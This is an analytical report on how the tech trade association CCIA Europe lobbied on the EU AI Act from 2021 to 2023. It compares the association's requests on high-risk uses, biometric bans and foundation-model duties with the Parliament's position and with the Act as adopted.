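# CCIA Europe's lobbying on the EU AI Act, 2021–2023

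## CCIA Europe, the AI Act and the documents that record the lobbying

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the governments of the member states adopted it in 2024. CCIA Europe, the Brussels office of an American trade body for technology companies called the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), was one of many organisations that tried to change the text during the negotiations. Between 2021 and 2023, CCIA Europe issued public statements, published position papers, wrote to negotiators and signed joint appeals with other industry groups.

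### The association, its members and its money

CCIA was founded in 1972 and has its main office in Washington. It lobbies in the United States, the EU and the United Kingdom, challenges laws in court, and produces economic research on the technology industry. It opened its Brussels office in 2009.

In January 2021, three months before the Commission's proposal, CCIA listed 27 members on its home page. The main AI developers among them were Google, Facebook (renamed Meta later that year) and Amazon. The chipmakers Intel and Samsung were also members, as were Twitter, Uber and the self-driving car company Waymo. Microsoft, Apple and OpenAI were not on the list. The absence of Microsoft and OpenAI matters because OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, later reshaped the debate over the Act, and Microsoft was OpenAI's close partner. Membership may have changed by the end of 2023, however. The news service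 Agence Europe described the members as mainly American in *CCIA urges future Danish Presidency of EU Council to postpone*. That fits the 2021 list, although it also included Britain's BT, Japan's Rakuten and Finland's Wolt.

Christian Borggreen ran the Brussels office for most of the period. He joined CCIA in August 2014 from the US Mission to the EU, where he worked on digital policy, according to *Christian Borggreen*, a profile by the think tank Bruegel. In February 2023 CCIA hired Boniface de Champris, a former public affairs consultant who is now the office's AI Policy Lead, to expand its work on AI (CCIA, 2023). It had earlier hired Victoria de Posson, whose portfolio, it said, included AI, copyright and digital services. On 20 September 2023, during the final negotiations on the Act, CCIA announced that Daniel Friedlaender, from the broadcaster Sky, would succeed Borggreen (CCIA,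 2023).

Organisations that lobby the EU institutions declare their costs in the EU Transparency Register, a public database. On LobbyFacts, a website that republishes the register's data, the entry *Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA)* lists costs of €400,000 to €499,999 for 2018, staff equal to four full-time lobbyists, and 49 meetings with the Commission in data that run to September 2021. The costs and meetings do not relate to AI alone, as CCIA's register entry also lists copyright, competition, tax, data protection, trade and telecommunications as subjects of its lobbying. The spending figure is also three years older than the Commission's proposal, so it is at best a rough guide to what the office could spend on the AI Act.

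*The Lobby Network* (Bank, Duffy and colleagues, 2021) put CCIA's budget at €400,000, a modest sum by industry standards, and ranked it fourth among the technology trade associations in Brussels. DigitalEurope came first with €1.25 million. Four companies on CCIA's January 2021 list (Google, Facebook, Amazon and Intel) declared a combined €15.75 million or so for their own lobbying, nearly forty times the association's budget. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported in *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow* (2023) that in two years Meta's annual lobbying budget had risen from €5.5 million to €8 million, and the whole sector's from €97 million to €113 million. CCIA's budget is thus a poor measure of the resources behind its positions, because its largest members could argue for the same positions themselves and several of them also funded DigitalEurope.

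### The Commission's proposal of April 2021

The Commission's 2021 proposal took a risk-based approach, which sets duties according to the risk an AI system poses. CCIA Europe welcomed the approach the same day. It took "risk-based" to mean that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, and the proposal came close to doing this.

The proposal's strictest part was a short list of banned practices, including social scoring by public authorities. Next came high-risk AI systems, which had to meet detailed requirements because of their intended uses. A system could be high-risk because it was a safety component of a product that EU law already regulated, such as a medical device, or because it served a purpose listed in Annex III, which covered sensitive areas including employment, credit and education. The European Commission's page on the adopted law, *AI Act*,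 gives examples that carry over from the proposal: software that sorts job applicants' CVs, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan.

Most of the duties for a high-risk system fell on its provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name. Before the first sale, the provider had to manage risks, check the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. For most systems in Annex III, the provider could assess its own compliance without an outside examiner. The company or public body that used the system in its work had fewer duties. This party was called the "user" in the 2021 text and the "deployer" in the final Act.

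Some systems outside the high-risk category had to meet transparency requirements. People talking to a chatbot, for example, had to be told that they were dealing with a machine. Most other AI systems faced few or no new obligations. Fines for the most serious breaches could reach 6% of a company's global revenue, a figure CCIA highlighted in its statement the same day.

The proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can serve many purposes, because it based duties on how a system is used. A model that can write poems, summarise contracts and rank job applicants has no obvious place in such a scheme until someone puts it to a specific use. If a large company built such a model and a small firm turned it into recruitment software, the 2021 text would make the small firm the provider of a high-risk system. The small firm would be responsible for the system's compliance,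 even though it had neither trained the model nor seen the training data. One of the main disputes of 2023 was whether part of that burden should move to the company that built the model.

### From proposal to law

A law of this kind needs the agreement of the Parliament and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states. Each body first settles its own version. The two then negotiate a common text with the Commission's help, and both vote on the result. A lobby group could approach somebody at every step, though the people and the amount of text still open changed from one step to the next.

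CCIA's first opportunity to influence the Act came before any draft was public. It responded to the Commission's 2020 consultations on AI and sent further recommendations on 31 March 2021, three weeks before the Commission presented its proposal. Lobbying at this stage can affect the basic structure of a law, while most of the later argument is about amendments.

The Council adopted its general approach, the member states' common negotiating position, in December 2022, days after ChatGPT appeared. National officials did most of the work in closed meetings, so lobby groups targeted ministries in the capitals and the governments' missions in Brussels. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory recounts in *Byte by byte* (2023) that the Council's text applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI but left the Commission to work out the details later.

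In the Parliament, two committees shared responsibility for the Act, one covering the internal market and consumer protection and the other civil liberties. Two members (MEPs), the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei and the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache, led the drafting as co-rapporteurs. Other MEPs tabled amendments, and the political groups negotiated over them. On 11 May 2023 the committees approved the resulting text by 83 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. According to the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023), four of the seven votes against came from The Left and three from conservative groups, while the abstentions ranged from The Left to the far right.

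The full Parliament followed on 14 June with 499 votes in favour, 28 against and 93 abstentions, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Because the majorities were about four-fifths, a lobby group had little to gain from the votes themselves and more to gain earlier, while the co-rapporteurs and the political groups were still settling the wording. The meetings that MEPs disclosed are consistent with this. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 277 on AI between January and early October 2023, of which 225 took place before the June vote.

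The Parliament's text went well beyond the proposal, adding duties for providers of foundation models, its term for models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. The final Act regulates "general-purpose AI models" instead. The Parliament also added the recommender systems of social media platforms with more than 45 million users to the high-risk list. That threshold came from the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, which puts extra duties on very large ones. Rules that burden the biggest companies or models more than the rest are called asymmetric regulation, and they directly affected several of CCIA's members.

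The trilogues, the closed negotiations between the Parliament, the Council and the Commission, began on the evening of the plenary vote. Spain chaired the Council from July and made the AI Act its main digital priority. Only a small circle of negotiators now controlled the text, but Council negotiators needed the backing of national governments, and the Commission, officially a mediator, supplied expertise and compromise wording. Lobbyists therefore approached both the Commission and national governments. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, meetings with the Commission about AI peaked in June and July 2023, and Google and Microsoft sent position papers to member states during the talks.

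Negotiators reached a political deal on the night of 8 to 9 December 2023, and CCIA's *Press Releases* list includes a statement dated 9 December. Technical drafting remained after the deal, and member states' ambassadors endorsed a full text only in February 2024. The Parliament gave its final approval on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and most of its duties were due to apply in stages after that.

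### What the documents can and cannot prove

CCIA Europe's press statements are the easiest of its documents to find and the least precise. They show its public position on a given day. In April 2021, for instance, Borggreen said he hoped the proposal would become clearer and more targeted to avoid "unnecessary red tape for developers and users", but that sentence does not show which article he wanted to change.

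Position papers and letters are better evidence of what a lobby group wanted, because they cite specific provisions and often propose replacement wording. During the trilogues, Meta sent governments a 134-page table with its preferred text beside the three institutions' versions. Corporate Europe Observatory published the table. But an association may ask for more in writing than it expects to get, and its staff may stress different points in a meeting. Its papers are also compromises among its members, any of which may be lobbying separately for a harder or softer position.

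Comparing the 2021 proposal, the Council's general approach, the Parliament's position and the final Act shows at which stage a provision appeared, changed or was removed, but not who caused the change. Microsoft, which was not on CCIA's 2021 list, told the Commission in March 2023 that regulation should focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", according to minutes that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained. OpenAI had made the same argument. CCIA Europe held much the same view, and the French government had its own reasons for wanting lighter rules on foundation models. When several parties ask for the same thing and get it, the legal texts do not show whose request influenced the legislators, or whether they would have made the same choice unprompted.

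Evidence of access has to come from registers and meeting logs, which have large gaps. Under the EU Transparency Register's *Guidelines*, registrants supply their own data and are responsible for its accuracy. LobbyFacts warns on CCIA's entry that the declared costs look "extraordinarily high" and may be overstated. Registrants declare spending in broad bands, and Corporate Europe Observatory adds up the bottom of each band, so its totals are probably too low.

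The Commission's records are the strongest, since Commissioners and their private offices may meet only registered lobbyists. But throughout the AI Act negotiations, only about 400 top officials had to disclose their meetings, so a 2022 conversation between CCIA Europe and a mid-level official working on the text would not appear in them. The Commission extended the duty to around 1,500 officials in early 2025 (Euronews, 2025).

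The Parliament's records are less complete. MEPs are not subject to the freedom of information requests that researchers can send to the Commission, so the logs seldom show what anyone discussed. The anti-corruption group Transparency International EU notes in *Who really has the EU's ear* that its own office can appear in MEPs' logs under several names, which makes it hard to match meetings with register entries. CCIA Europe is also known as CCIA and by a five-word full name, so its meetings could easily be hard to match too, and a count of those with MEPs could miss some.

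Outside investigators have filled some of these gaps, mainly with documents that governments released on request. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group with a stake in the outcome, did the most work on the AI Act. Its *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023), published during the December negotiations, urged lawmakers to put "public interest over corporate greed". Readers can check the documents the group published, but its conclusions about what the lobbying caused need more caution. It found AI meetings in the Parliament by searching their descriptions for AI terms, so its counts would have missed a meeting logged only as "digital policy".

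A convincing case that CCIA Europe influenced the Act would need a dated request for specific wording, a later draft that adopted it, evidence of contact in between with the people who wrote that draft, and some reason to think that other parties asking for the same thing did not cause the change. The first two are often available. The contacts are much harder to trace, especially for the trilogues, where the negotiators met in private and the European Ombudsman had to ask the Parliament to consider publishing the working documents.

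## Statements and position papers on high-risk uses and bans, 2021–2023

In its letter to the Commission of 31 March 2021, CCIA Europe asked that new requirements cover only a "narrowly defined set" of high-risk applications. It also argued against mandatory conformity assessments, which are checks that a product meets the legal requirements before it goes on sale. CCIA (2021) warned that these would delay AI products in the EU and encourage European innovators to launch elsewhere. In June 2020, CCIA (2020) had already proposed to the Commission that companies test their own high-risk applications before launch, with authorities intervening afterwards "when required and in limited circumstances".

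Others pressed the Commission in the opposite direction. In its *Response to the European Commission's consultation on AI*, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge recommended above all keeping mandatory assessments by independent testing centres. EDRi's *Civil society call for the introduction of red lines* (2021), an open letter from campaign groups, asked six commissioners to rule out uses of AI that violate fundamental rights.

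### The public statements, April 2021 to June 2023

The April 2021 proposal let most providers of Annex III systems assess themselves, which was close to what CCIA had suggested in 2020. This may be why CCIA Europe responded so warmly. Apart from a request for clarification, its main reservation was Borggreen's remark, reported by CCIA, that "regulation alone will not make the EU a leader in AI". CCIA Europe did not discuss conformity assessments for high-risk systems in general again in its later statements.

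On 4 October 2021, CCIA (2021) announced a joint letter with more specific complaints, signed with nine other associations. These included Delivery Platforms Europe and Move EU, which represent delivery and ride-hailing companies. The *Joint Letter on the European Commission’s Proposal for an AI Act* (2021) objected that the definition of AI covered "statistical methods" that most software companies use. It called the requirement for "complete" and error-free training data impossible to meet, and questioned why "task allocation" at work should count as high-risk. It also asked for a better division of duties along the supply chain.

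Some of these points became law. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires only that training data be free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible". The signatories had also complained that the term "safety component" was open to interpretation. Legislators addressed this in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act. A component that serves only convenience or performance, for example, no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

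CCIA Europe published its first position paper on the proposal in January 2022. In the press release, policy adviser Inma Perez Ruiz asked for "a proper risk assessment" to decide when a use was high-risk, and for more clarity about what the law prohibited. When the Parliament's co-rapporteurs presented their draft report in April, CCIA Europe welcomed their amendments in *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), but wanted a narrower definition of AI and warned against "blanket bans". It accepted bans only for specific uses that were clearly contrary to fundamental rights.

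A year later, CCIA Europe was much less polite. It headlined its statement on the May 2023 committee vote "EU Lawmakers Favour Regulation Over Innovation in Key Vote". It credited the committees with aligning the definition of AI with the OECD's and raising the threshold for high-risk status, but accused MEPs of abandoning the Act's risk-based structure by lengthening the lists of banned and high-risk uses. After the plenary vote on 14 June, CCIA Europe repeated the accusation in its headline and left out the praise for the threshold.

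The accusation was only partly fair. The Parliament's text did depart significantly from the Commission's and the Council's versions, according to *The latest version of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, an article from the legal publisher Chambers. But it still tied duties to levels of risk, and SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023) describes it as a risk-based text. The higher threshold that CCIA Europe had welcomed in May made the Act more sensitive to risk than the proposal, under which a listed purpose was enough to make a system high-risk. CCIA Europe's real objection was that MEPs saw significant risks where it saw few or none.

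CCIA Europe's underlying position had barely changed since 2020. It still wanted a short high-risk list and few bans, and it still warned that strict rules would drive innovation out of Europe. Its tone had changed along with the text it was responding to.

### The July 2023 requests and the adopted Act

CCIA Europe softened its tone again during the trilogues, when it needed to persuade negotiators. Its paper *Towards a balanced and future-proof AI Act* (2023) makes 12 recommendations, cites individual provisions and calls several of the Parliament's aims commendable. Recommendations 7 to 12 deal with high-risk uses, bans and exports. The table compares the main requests with the Parliament's position and the Act as adopted in 2024.

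| CCIA Europe's request | Parliament's text, June 2023 | Final text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a risk test for uses listed in Annex III | High-risk only if the system poses a significant risk | Exemption for systems without significant risk, but never for profiling |
| Make notice to regulators voluntary | Mandatory notice from providers claiming low risk | No prior notice; provider documents its assessment and registers the system |
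| Remove very large platforms' recommender systems | High-risk | Not on the list |
| Remove systems for influencing elections | High-risk | High-risk |
| Remove registration by gatekeepers that use high-risk AI | Mandatory | No such duty |
| Replace "behaviour" with "performance" in the task allocation rule | "Behaviour" | "Behaviour" |
| Keep the exception for fraud detection | Exception | Exception |
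| Limit the ban on real-time biometric identification to public authorities | Ban for all users in public spaces | Ban for law enforcement, with exceptions |
| Regulate biometric categorisation through transparency duties | Ban for sensitive or protected traits | Ban for some traits; high-risk for others |
| Exempt safety uses from the workplace emotion-recognition ban | No safety exception | Exception for medical or safety reasons |
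| Keep low-risk emotion recognition off the high-risk list | High-risk where not banned | High-risk where not banned |
| Drop the export ban | Ban on exporting prohibited systems | No export ban |

### The test for high-risk status

The Council wanted to exempt Annex III systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. The Parliament wanted to cover only those that posed a significant risk of harm, judged by severity, intensity, probability and duration. CCIA Europe supported combining the two tests. It also asked for Commission guidelines with concrete cases, and argued that a longer Annex III would cancel out the benefit of a better test.

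The final test draws on both versions. The adopted wording, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, exempts a listed system from high-risk status if it poses no significant risk and meets one of four conditions, such as performing a narrow procedural task. Software that only puts CVs into a standard format could qualify, but software that ranks applicants could not, because a system that profiles people is always high-risk. This limits the exemption's value in hiring, credit and staff management, where software is often meant to assess people. The guidelines CCIA Europe wanted were due by 2 February 2026 under the Act, but the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) were still a draft that May.

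The Parliament wanted providers that claimed their systems were not high-risk to notify the national regulator, which would have three months to object. CCIA Europe said this would overload regulators and cause deadlocks. It compared the procedure with the marketing authorisation that EU law reserves for exceptionally risky products such as medicines. The comparison was exaggerated, because a medicine cannot go on sale while the regulator is still deciding. Under the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), a provider could launch its system before the three months were up, though it risked a fine if it had misclassified the system.

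CCIA Europe also argued that heavy penalties already gave providers a strong incentive to classify their systems correctly. That incentive depends on the chance of being caught. A provider saves money by deciding that its system is not high-risk, and the regulator may never learn of the decision unless the provider has to notify it. To address this, the final Act requires the provider to record its assessment, register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to regulators on request. The Act left out the prior notice that CCIA Europe opposed, but did not adopt the purely voluntary process it wanted.

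The 2026 amendments simplified registration, which the law firm Lewis Silkin lists among the main reforms in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Providers no longer have to enter a summary of their reasons or the countries where they sell the system. Legislators kept the duty to register, calling it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" in the 2026 regulation. They also delayed the requirements for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. CCIA Europe's *Position Paper on the European Commission’s Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) had called for more realistic deadlines in January 2026.

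### Platforms, elections and gatekeepers

CCIA Europe objected to asymmetric regulation most strongly in the case of recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts or videos a user sees. It said these systems merely personalised content and posed no significant risk in themselves. The DSA already required very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks from these systems, and only the Commission enforced those duties, so a second set of rules under other authorities could conflict with them. CCIA Europe also rejected company size as a measure of risk, writing that an AI system "is either high-risk, or it is not".

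The two laws overlap, but the DSA makes a platform examine its effects on society, while the AI Act's high-risk rules govern how a provider builds, documents and oversees a system. In its recitals, the European Parliament reasoned that very large platforms can strongly influence public opinion and elections, and that meeting the AI Act's requirements would help them comply with the DSA. The argument about size is also weaker here than elsewhere, because a ranking algorithm that might sway a national debate on a platform with 45 million users could not do so on a forum with a thousand members.

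Recommender systems do not appear in the final Annex III, and the 2026 amendments did not add them. The amendments did address the concern about conflicting enforcement. The Commission now supervises AI systems embedded in very large platforms, starting from the risk assessment and audit the platform already carries out under the DSA.

CCIA Europe made the same argument about overlap against listing systems intended to influence elections or voting as high-risk, citing the DSA and a planned regulation on political advertising. This time the argument failed. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, which reproduces the consolidated law of July 2026, shows the category still in Annex III, with an exception for tools that only help to organise a campaign. One reason to keep the category is that the DSA's systemic-risk duties apply only to very large platforms and search engines,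 so they would not cover a small firm selling a chatbot designed to persuade voters.

The last dispute about size involved "gatekeepers", the companies that the Commission designates under the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for large platforms. The Parliament wanted them to register every high-risk system they used before putting it into service. CCIA Europe objected that many gatekeeper services have few users, and that reach alone does not make a system dangerous. One could argue in reply that a public record matters most where a few companies deal with very many people. Under the final Article 49, users of high-risk systems have to register only if they are public bodies or act for them. A gatekeeper that develops its own Annex III system must generally still register it as the provider.

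### Task allocation and fraud detection

CCIA Europe renewed the 2021 joint letter's complaint about task allocation in a narrower form. By July 2023 the Parliament and the Council had both limited this high-risk category to systems that assign work based on "individual behaviour, personal traits or characteristics". CCIA Europe, whose members in 2021 included Uber and the delivery company Wolt, still found this too broad. It said that behaviour could include a person's location, which a ride-hailing service needs to send the nearest driver, and that systems that route call-centre calls by language or schedule railway staff by their preferences might also become high-risk. It proposed the word "performance" instead, and warned of overlap with a planned directive on platform work.

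The examples show an ambiguity, but "performance" would have left a large gap. An app could give fewer jobs to drivers who often reject offers or refuse to work at night, and its operator could say it was responding to their choices, not to how well they drove. Such a system directly affects the income of people paid by the job. Negotiators kept "behaviour". The two institutions had already agreed on nearly the same wording, so CCIA Europe had little disagreement to exploit. The general exemption may not help ride-hailing companies either, because EU data protection law counts some automated analysis of a person's location or movements as profiling.

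The Act treats systems that assess creditworthiness as high-risk. CCIA Europe asked negotiators only to keep the Parliament's exception for systems that detect financial fraud, saying that companies need them to meet their obligations under EU financial law. Negotiators kept the exception, although a customer whom a fraud system wrongly flags may have as much trouble getting a loan as one with a poor credit score.

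### Biometric and export bans

The Parliament proposed a complete ban on real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, such as cameras that pick out faces in a crowd. CCIA Europe wanted the ban to apply only to public authorities, and argued that the Parliament's wording would outlaw voice assistants. The example was weak, because an assistant can obey a spoken command without identifying the speaker, and private homes are not publicly accessible spaces. The final ban is narrower than the one CCIA Europe proposed. It covers only law enforcement and allows exceptions, such as searches for kidnapping victims. Other remote biometric identification is classed as high-risk where the law permits it. The Act also defines remote biometric identification as taking place without a person's active involvement, which helps to exclude ordinary voice assistants.

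Biometric categorisation means sorting people into groups by their physical or behavioural features. The Parliament wanted to ban it for sensitive or protected characteristics. CCIA Europe replied that the technology could estimate users' ages to protect children, detect deepfakes and reduce bias in datasets. It preferred the Commission and Council's approach, which relied on transparency duties. But telling people about a system does little to protect those it has already classified by religion or sexual orientation.

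The final Act bans systems that infer certain traits from biometric data, including race, political opinions, religion and sexual orientation. Age is not one of them, so the ban does not cover the child-protection example, but such a system may still be high-risk under Annex III because age is a protected characteristic. Since 2 December 2026, the 2026 amendments have also banned AI systems for making non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack adequate safeguards.

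The Parliament also wanted to stop companies in the EU from selling prohibited systems abroad. The moral argument for this is that a practice that violates people's rights in the EU also violates them elsewhere. CCIA Europe called the aim "laudable and necessary" but said that the Act's legal basis did not allow export bans and that such bans could breach the EU's trade commitments. It wanted general export-control law to deal with the matter, after international coordination. It added that a unilateral ban could hinder cooperation on healthcare and weather forecasting, but did not explain how a ban on exporting social-scoring software, for example, would do so. The final Act has no export ban.

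### An alarm for drowsy drivers

CCIA Europe's most vivid example was a system that detects when a driver is falling asleep and sounds an alarm. The Commission's 2021 proposal would not have prohibited it. *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025), on the law blog Global Workplace Law & Policy, points out that the workplace emotion-recognition ban came later. The Parliament added a ban on inferring emotions in settings including work and education, and its definition of emotion recognition also covered "states of mind", which could arguably include drowsiness.

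CCIA Europe overstated the ban's effect when it said the ban would "entirely" prohibit these life-saving alarms. A private car is not a workplace, so the ban mainly threatened alarms for lorry, bus and taxi drivers, and even for them it was unclear whether sleepiness counted as an emotion. Still, a manufacturer would have had reason to worry about selling the alarm to a haulage company. CCIA Europe proposed either exempting systems used for "physical and non-physical safety" or replacing the ban with a high-risk listing for specific uses.

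Negotiators kept the ban but added an exception for systems intended for "medical or safety reasons", as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* puts it. The think tank Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* sets out four conditions that must all hold before the ban applies. Someone must sell or use the system, it must infer emotions, the setting must be work or education, and the purpose must not be medical or safety-related. A driver-fatigue alarm in a lorry cab meets the first and third conditions but fails the last, because its purpose is to prevent crashes. The law firm Bird & Bird's *AI & the Workplace* gives driver fatigue as an example of a permitted use.

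It also fails the second condition. Under recital 18 of the Act, emotion recognition does not include detecting physical states such as pain or fatigue, and the recital names systems that detect tiredness in professional drivers and pilots. The alarm would therefore be lawful even without the exception CCIA Europe requested.

The exception matters more for systems that actually infer emotions, but it is narrower than CCIA Europe's phrase "non-physical safety" suggests. According to Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025), the Commission's draft guidelines exclude general wellbeing from the exception, so an employer may not use emotion recognition to look for burnout or depression. If a haulage company used the same camera to tell managers which drivers seemed bored or angry, the ban would normally apply. If the company had a genuine safety reason for detecting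 anger, the system would be lawful but high-risk.

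## Letters and position papers on foundation models, 2023

Both the Council and the Parliament tried to fill the gap that the 2021 proposal had left on general-purpose AI. The Council wrote rules for general-purpose AI systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes, while the Parliament wrote rules for foundation models themselves, however they were later used. CCIA Europe preferred the Council's approach and spent the second half of 2023 trying to keep most of the Parliament's rules out of the final text.

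### The two drafts

Article 4b of the Council of the EU's general approach (2022) required a general-purpose system that could serve as a high-risk system, or as part of one, to meet the Act's high-risk requirements. The Commission would first adapt those requirements to general-purpose AI in secondary legislation, within 18 months of the Act's entry into force. The provider would then assess its own compliance and give other companies the information they needed to build high-risk products on its system.

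Article 4c exempted providers from all these requirements if their instructions explicitly excluded every high-risk use. Providers had to make the exclusion in good faith, and it did not count if they had sufficient reason to expect misuse. A provider that learned of misuse also had to act against it.

Article 28b of the Parliament's June 2023 text, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, covered every foundation model, including open-source ones. Providers would have to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. They would also have to check their training data for bias, test the model throughout its development, limit its energy use and register it in an EU database. Providers of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, would also have to follow the Act's transparency rules for systems that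 interact with people, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

Under a separate provision, Article 28(2), a customer who turned an ordinary system into a high-risk one became the new provider. The original provider had to hand over technical documentation and give reasonable help.

### What CCIA Europe asked for in July

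In the first six recommendations of its July paper, CCIA Europe combined the parts it liked from the Council's and Parliament's drafts. It adopted the Council's principle that duties should arise only from high-risk uses, but warned that the Council's wording could also cover simple programs that recognise straight lines. It also adopted Article 28(2) from the Parliament's draft. It wanted no conformity assessment for general-purpose AI.

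The paper is somewhat inconsistent about which duties should remain. Its first recommendation accepts "a set of tailored obligations" for models deployed in a high-risk area. The third narrows this to documentation and assistance for companies that build products on the model. Either version would have been binding law, so CCIA Europe accepted some regulation of general-purpose AI, but it opposed a separate layer of duties for foundation models as such. If legislators insisted on one, it said, the duties had to be "proportionate and technically implementable".

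CCIA Europe objected to Article 28b partly because of an "obligation to involve independent experts", which it called unworkable. This overstated the text, which gives their involvement only as an example of an appropriate method.

CCIA Europe wanted to keep the Council's exemption for providers that forbid high-risk uses and extend it to foundation models. It also wanted to exempt companies that use a model only in their own services, arguing that they keep full control and the risks stay very low. The information duties are pointless for these companies, since they have no downstream company to inform, but full control does not make the risk low, because a company can do harm with a system it controls.

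The paper argued that the deployer should bear most of the responsibility because it knows what the system is for. The deployer and the original provider could settle by contract how much help the provider owed. A start-up negotiating with a very large model developer might not get much help. The Parliament had anticipated this problem in Article 28a, under which a small firm would not be bound by unfair terms that a company imposed on it.

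In the last of its six requests, CCIA Europe asked that the new rules not apply to general-purpose AI and foundation models already on the market unless their makers changed them significantly. All three institutions agreed on the same exemption for high-risk systems.

### From September to the final trilogue

On 29 September, 15 associations published the *Joint industry call for a risk-based AI Act that truly fosters innovation* (2023), which CCIA Europe said it had led. The statement briefly repeated the main July requests and added that developers should be able to "limit liability for actions by third parties". The signatories also asked legislators to protect open-source AI. They included national associations from France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Slovakia and Lithuania, which gave the campaign representation in national capitals.

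By October the negotiators were considering a tiered system, with heavier duties for the largest models. CCIA Europe responded with a letter, *Asymmetric Regulation of Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* (2023), to the Spanish presidency and three MEPs, including both co-rapporteurs. The letter is dated 19 October, and CCIA Europe published it on 23 October, the day before a trilogue. Daniel Friedlaender, the new head of office, signed the letter, which mainly opposes extra duties for a few providers or models "irrespective of risk or use".

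The tiered plan then met much more powerful opponents. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper on 18 November arguing that the risks lay in applications, not in the technology. They wanted a code of conduct for foundation models, with sanctions only after repeated breaches. Three days earlier, Benifei had said that leaving the matter to later implementing acts might break the deadlock but was "not the desired scenario". Genna (2024) notes in *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* that four governments can be enough to block a law in the Council, so opposition from three large ones was a serious threat.

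The three governments and CCIA Europe shared a premise but wanted different rules. Under the governments' code, developers would publish technical data sheets on their foundation models, including the results of bias studies, whether or not anyone used the models for high-risk purposes. This requirement was broader than the duties CCIA Europe had accepted in July, but its enforcement would be much weaker.

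CCIA and five other associations signed another appeal on 27 November. The *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023) criticised plans to label models "highly capable" or "high impact" by criteria with no clear link to risk. It asked for a formal mechanism for sharing information between model providers and deployers. It also set conditions for "any obligations" on foundation models, such as a role for industry and outside experts in shaping them. This reads as if the associations no longer expected to keep such obligations out of the Act.

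A day later the Spanish presidency sent member states a compromise, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). All providers of general-purpose AI models would have to evaluate and document their models, inform downstream companies, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the potential to do serious harm across the EU, would have extra duties. The draft presumed a model posed systemic risk if its training took more than 10^26 operations or it had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

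### The adopted rules

The Act kept the two tiers, the first of which covers all general-purpose AI models. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, providers of these models must keep technical documentation for regulators, inform downstream companies, adopt a copyright policy and publish a training-data summary. Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose systemic risk.

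Genna lists the additional duties for models with systemic risk: evaluation, including adversarial tests designed to make the model fail; reducing systemic risks; reporting serious incidents; and cybersecurity. The evaluation duty became narrower, since the presidency's draft had applied it to every model. The computing threshold became stricter, falling to a tenth of the presidency's figure, or 10^25 operations according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

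Two other provisions matter for CCIA Europe's requests. *Article 25* covers companies that alter or rebrand an AI system, and *Article 111* covers products already on the market (both on artificialintelligenceact.eu).

| CCIA Europe's request | Adopted Act |
|---|---|
| Duties only for high-risk uses | Duties for all general-purpose AI models (Article 53) |
| Exemption for providers that forbid high-risk uses | None for models; providers of AI systems that forbid high-risk changes need not hand over documentation (Article 25) |
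| Documentation for downstream companies | Required (Articles 25 and 53) |
| A company that makes a system high-risk becomes its provider | Adopted (Article 25) |
| No heavier duties based on size | Extra duties for models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations (Articles 51 and 55) |
| No summary of copyrighted training data | Public summary of all training content (Article 53) |
| No duties for models already on the market unless substantially modified | Models released before 2 August 2025 must comply by 2 August 2027 (Article 111) |

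CCIA Europe got most of what it wanted on the division of responsibilities between companies, where the Council and the Parliament already largely agreed with it. It failed to prevent a separate layer of duties for models, but had more success with its fallback request that those duties be proportionate, because most models face only documentation, copyright and transparency requirements. Codes of practice, which the three governments had wanted in place of legal rules, became a way for providers to show that they comply with those rules.

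### Whether risk depends only on use

CCIA Europe's central argument holds for many harms. The same language model can be used to suggest recipes or to reject loan applications, and only the second use threatens anyone's access to credit. A rule that treated both alike would burden the recipe service for no benefit.

Researchers including Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute and Timnit Gebru of the Distributed AI Research Institute had already argued in a policy brief that this was not enough. According to the Mozilla Foundation's summary of the brief, general-purpose models carry risks from their data and design into many products, and companies further down the chain cannot effectively remove those risks. For example, if a model has learned from its training data to rate women's CVs lower, a small recruitment firm that builds on it can test the results and correct some of them, but unlike the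 model's developer, it cannot inspect the data or retrain the model.

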